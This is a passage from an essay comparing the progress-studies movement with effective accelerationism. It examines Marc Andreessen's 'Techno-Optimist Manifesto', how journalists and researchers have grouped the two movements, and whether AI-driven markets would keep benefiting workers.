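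The history and economics in Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" could come from a progress writer. In one of its opening quotations, the policy analyst Marian Tupy asks why living standards took off in the eighteenth century, which is more or less the founding question of progress studies. Andreessen explains productivity growth and lists problems that people solved with inventions, such as hunger with high-yield crops and darkness with electric light. He regrets that America stopped building nuclear power stations, and stagnation is first on his list of enemies. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. Andreessen calls innovation philanthropic because the rest goes to everyone else. This is a humanist argument, because it values technology for its benefits to users.

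Other passages in the manifesto are much closer to e/acc. Andreessen calls the market "a form of intelligence", says he believes in accelerationism, and wants to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". He borrows the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land. He also claims that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder". However, he leaves out e/acc's physics-based claims about entropy and the will of the universe, and he doesn't suggest that minds should leave biology behind.

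Andreessen also reverses Land's meaning. In Land's account the machine leaves humans behind, but Andreessen writes that it "may be the most pro-human thing there is" and that "all the machines work for us." Following the economist Julian Simon, he calls people the ultimate resource. He hopes for a population of 50 billion or more, so he is not looking forward to human extinction.

He is less clear about whether people can choose their future. He defines accelerationism as deliberately pushing technology forward "to ensure the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's idea that advances in technology speed up further advances. But a real law would hold whether or not anyone pushed. Near the end, he quotes the physicist David Deutsch's view that "the future is open, not predetermined", which is consistent with Crawford's view. A reader can therefore find support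 in the manifesto for either movement's view of history.

Andreessen and Crawford disagree about safety and choice. Andreessen says a campaign to demoralise society has gone by names such as "risk management" and "trust and safety", whereas Crawford regards safety as part of progress. Andreessen also accepts that machines take some choices away from people, but thinks the freedom that comes with wealth outweighs the loss. Crawford could accept that trade-off for small choices, but not if machines were deciding society's direction.

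### Would the machines keep working for people?

Andreessen can combine Land's machine with humanism only if the machine keeps benefiting people once AI can do their jobs. He relies on comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's explanation of why someone who is better at everything still gains by trading. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still hires him, because she can't bill for legal work while she is typing. Andreessen concludes that free markets guarantee high employment no matter how good technology gets.

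But the example depends on the lawyer's time being scarce, whereas a company can run more copies of an AI. Suppose one copy does a day's secretarial work for $2. An employer with no other reason to prefer a human won't pay the secretary much more than $2 for the same day's work. Ricardo's principle implies that the secretary will still have something to sell, but not that he'll earn enough to live on.

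Andreessen would reply that prices will fall too, since he wants physical goods to become "as cheap as pencils". If food and clothes cost almost nothing, even a tiny wage would buy a lot. But the secretary also needs somewhere to live, and better AI doesn't create more land. AI companies building data centres might bid up the price of land and electricity.

Andreessen's claim that "all the machines work for us" is a prediction. If it proved wrong, he would have to decide whether he valued the machine or the people more, and his manifesto doesn't address that choice.

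### The 56 patron saints

Andreessen ends with a list of 56 "patron saints of techno-optimism" instead of footnotes. Jezos and bayeslord come first and second only because the list is alphabetical by first name, with Twitter handles at the top. They and Land are the only people on it with a close connection to e/acc's founding ideas.

Many more of the saints wrote books that people in the progress movement read. They include Deirdre McCloskey, Simon, Deutsch, Paul Romer and the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who has since won a Nobel prize. Some of them hold views unlike Land's. Mokyr, for example, argues that rising prosperity isn't a law of nature and that people have to bring it about deliberately, according to UnHerd (2025).

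Andreessen names two of e/acc's founders. He also names the progress movement's favourite authors, but none of its organisers, such as Tyler Cowen, Patrick Collison or Crawford. A reporter trying to work out which current movement the manifesto belonged to would find e/acc in the list and might never notice the progress movement.

The list also includes people who belong to neither movement, such as Andy Warhol, and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. The most controversial is Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet who founded Futurism and later helped write the manifesto of Italian fascism. Andreessen paraphrases Marinetti's call for a "violent assault" on the unknown, changing "poetry" to "technology", while Crawford's writing about factories and fire brigades contains no similar language.

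### How writers have sorted them

Early news coverage mostly treated the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" as Marc Andreessen's own opinion. Fortune ran three articles about it within two days. Jones (2023) emphasised his faith in human power and population growth. Roberts (2023) found the manifesto "less notable for its substance than for its style". Meyer (2023) didn't believe Andreessen's claim that his philosophy was neither political nor utopian. VentureBeat called the manifesto a "full-throated defense of technology and capitalism", and Gizmodo Australia called it "a big apology for unrestrained capitalism". Both descriptions fit its economics well enough, and a journalist could have written either without knowing about e/acc.

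Later writers tied Andreessen's manifesto more firmly to e/acc. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* describes him as "formalizing" a position already popular with technology executives and with posters such as Jezos. RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* (2026) goes further, stating that he proclaimed himself a "de facto spokesman" for the effective accelerationists, which he did not do. The phrase "effective accelerationism" appears nowhere in the manifesto, although he did call two of the movement's founders saints. Techdirt uses the manifesto as its example of e/acc and describes its vision as feudal, with rich technologists deciding humanity's course.

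Other critics compared e/acc with effective altruism (EA) and did not discuss the progress movement. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* discusses how e/acc relates to the "TESCREAL bundle", a group of futurist philosophies that includes transhumanism and EA. Mother Jones (2024) traces e/acc to Land and says its current supporters disown his far-right views. Some do, but Andreessen put Land on his list.

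Only two of the pieces really conflate the progress movement and e/acc. The Stanford Review, a student paper, writes that the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the Progress Forum "explore" e/acc, and names Andreessen as e/acc's patron saint. The Progress Forum is the progress movement's discussion site, so a reader could easily conclude that it belongs to e/acc. The other piece is a Marketplace interview after the 2024 election, in which Nadia Asparouhova called e/acc "almost like an umbrella term" for the many subcultures that had formed in the technology industry since the mid-2010s.

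Earlier that year, Asparouhova had distinguished the two more carefully in The New Atlantis, counting progress studies as a tribe of its own. She added that much of the industry's new activity wasn't associated with e/acc but came from "the same psychological place" as e/acc. Leicht also separates maximal accelerationists from more moderate supporters of technology, though he doesn't identify these groups with e/acc and the progress movement.

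The table sorts these 17 pieces by how each introduces its subject, so any of them might still distinguish the two movements in a later paragraph.

| How the piece treats the two movements | Pieces |
|---|---|
| Merges them | The Stanford Review, Marketplace |
| Separates them, or separates similar groups | The New Atlantis, Leicht |
| Describes e/acc or accelerationists alone | Citation Needed, Truthdig, Mother Jones, 404 Media, Techdirt, Tran, RealClearBooks |
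| Describes the progress movement alone | UnHerd |
| Describes the manifesto as Andreessen's own view | Meyer, Roberts, Jones, VentureBeat, Gizmodo Australia |

These pieces aren't a random sample. All are in English, most are American, and five appeared around the manifesto's release. Most came from searches for e/acc and for Andreessen, so the sample was bound to include few articles about the progress movement. It can't show how often journalists in general confuse the two, or whether they do so more than they used to. Writers in the sample left the progress movement out far more often than they mistook it for e/acc.

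Leaving the progress movement out can have much the same effect, as in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025). In that paper, Oldenburg and Papyshev compared how existential-risk advocates, accelerationists and critical AI scholars imagine the future. They chose one text for each group and asked four sets of questions about its desired future, its social values, its view of science, and whether people can change AI's course. They used Andreessen's manifesto for accelerationism and statements by research institutes for the other two groups, explaining that formal organisations are less common among accelerationists.

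Oldenburg and Papyshev write that accelerationists reject regulation. That is true of e/acc, but the Institute for Progress had sent the White House detailed advice on AI five months before their paper came out. They didn't use that advice, which is hard to reconcile with their claim. They also write that Andreessen sees AI as a catalyst for "human flourishing", but they didn't use the *Notes*, in which Jezos and bayeslord don't make human flourishing the goal. Andreessen's manifesto is therefore a poor guide to both movements, because it makes the progress movement look more reckless than it is and e/acc look more humanist than it is.

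Oldenburg and Papyshev say they offer a snapshot, not a survey of every position. Anyone who compares whole movements has to choose some text, and Andreessen's is famous and clearly written. But readers can mistake a conclusion about one investor's essay for a conclusion about everyone who wants faster AI.

### The case for treating them as one

Outsiders have some good reasons to group the movements together. Their funding overlaps indirectly. Y Combinator, which Garry Tan now runs, helped launch Collison's company, Stripe, and Andreessen's firm was an early investor in it. Tan and Andreessen are e/acc's two best-known endorsers, and Stripe's publishing arm owns *Works in Progress*. Investing in a payments company isn't the same as funding a magazine, but these people do move in the same circles.

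The two movements also share some guests and readers. Sam Altman and Michael Kratsios gave keynotes at the 2025 Progress Conference. Kratsios advises a president whose AI policies critics call accelerationist. Crawford's December 2025 newsletter, *Claude’s soul, industrial leapfrogging, slop from the 1700s*, advertised a founders' dinner series run by Andreessen's firm. Noah Smith, whose humanism is close to Crawford's, endorsed Andreessen's manifesto.

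Dean Ball's career also links the two movements. He was a fellow of the Roots of Progress Institute in 2024 and later worked on AI policy in the White House, where he helped write the AI Action Plan. Tran says the plan puts speed first and safeguards later. But Ball also praised California's SB 53 after opposing the stricter SB 1047. Critics can reasonably cite his career as evidence that the progress movement supplies people to an accelerationist government, though Crawford's admirers can use it to argue that such people bring more careful views with them.

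The overlap with e/acc has limits. In the same newsletter, Crawford estimated that the progress and abundance movements overlap by 80 to 90 per cent, and he has never said anything similar about e/acc. The Roots of Progress Institute collected a dozen write-ups of the 2025 conference and five articles from a related magazine issue, and none is by Verdon, bayeslord, Andreessen or Tan. This is weak evidence, since people can attend a conference without writing about it.

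Molly White gives a more general reason to look past philosophical differences, arguing in Citation Needed that EA and e/acc thinly disguise the technology industry's ordinary pursuit of money. An effective altruist can justify a well-paid job at a harmful company by giving away the salary, and an effective accelerationist can justify building almost anything by pointing to its possible benefits. Both also expect AGI soon, which in her view distracts from the harm AI already does to badly paid workers and artists. She asks where one can find a former billionaire who adopted either philosophy and decided that their own wealth was indefensible.

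White doesn't mention the progress movement, but her argument easily extends to it because the movement sells conference sponsorships to companies, celebrates founders, and wants the government to help AI developers build data centres faster.

One way to test White's suspicion is to ask whether a philosophy ever leads its supporters to recommend something that costs the industry money. The progress movement sometimes does. Crawford praises workers' compensation laws, and the Institute for Progress wanted to restrict Nvidia's sales to China. Andreessen's manifesto does less well on this test, though it lists monopolies and cartels as enemies. White's argument is also harder to apply to EA than she allows, because the effective altruists who want to slow AI down would cost its developers a great deal of money. She is right that money helps some ideas spread faster than others, but an idea that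 people profit from can still be true.

### Allies with different aims

Tran's article gives good reason not to infer shared beliefs from shared politics. When Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI, Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, helped organise the opposition, and progressive Democrats also opposed the idea. Nobody concludes from this that they share a philosophy. Tran calls such alliances "unlikely coalitions", held together by shared stakes rather than ideology, and hopes that safetyists and skeptics will form one.

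If Crawford and e/acc's followers both oppose a licensing law, a legislator who only wants to count votes can group them together. The grouping becomes misleading when the legislator asks what they would support instead, or what they would do if AI made the economy grow while most people lost their say in it.

The confusion somewhat damages the progress movement's credibility. People who hear Crawford introduced as an accelerationist may assume he dismisses safety or doesn't mind if machines replace humanity, and may miss how much he agrees with someone like McGrail. The damage seems modest so far, and Scott Wiener was still on the 2026 conference programme. But voters have turned against AI companies, so being mistaken for their loudest supporters will probably hurt the movement more than it used to.

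Treating the two as one also hurts e/acc. E/acc has no official candidate and has followers on the left as well as the right, but 404 Media jokes that effective accelerationists "methodically blew off each of their toes" by backing Trump. Tan, who calls himself a Democrat, gets little benefit from a label that ties him to Trump. E/acc's founders also miss out on serious criticism. A reviewer who attacks Andreessen's economics doesn't address the founders' claims about thermodynamics or consciousness, so the founders have no reason to defend or improve those claims.

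Treating the two as one may hurt legislators most. A committee that invites one accelerationist, one safetyist and one skeptic may believe it has heard every side. But if the accelerationist is Crawford, the committee won't hear that some people who want faster AI don't care whether humans stay in charge, and if it is Andreessen, the committee won't hear that others who want faster AI would also like companies to test it first.
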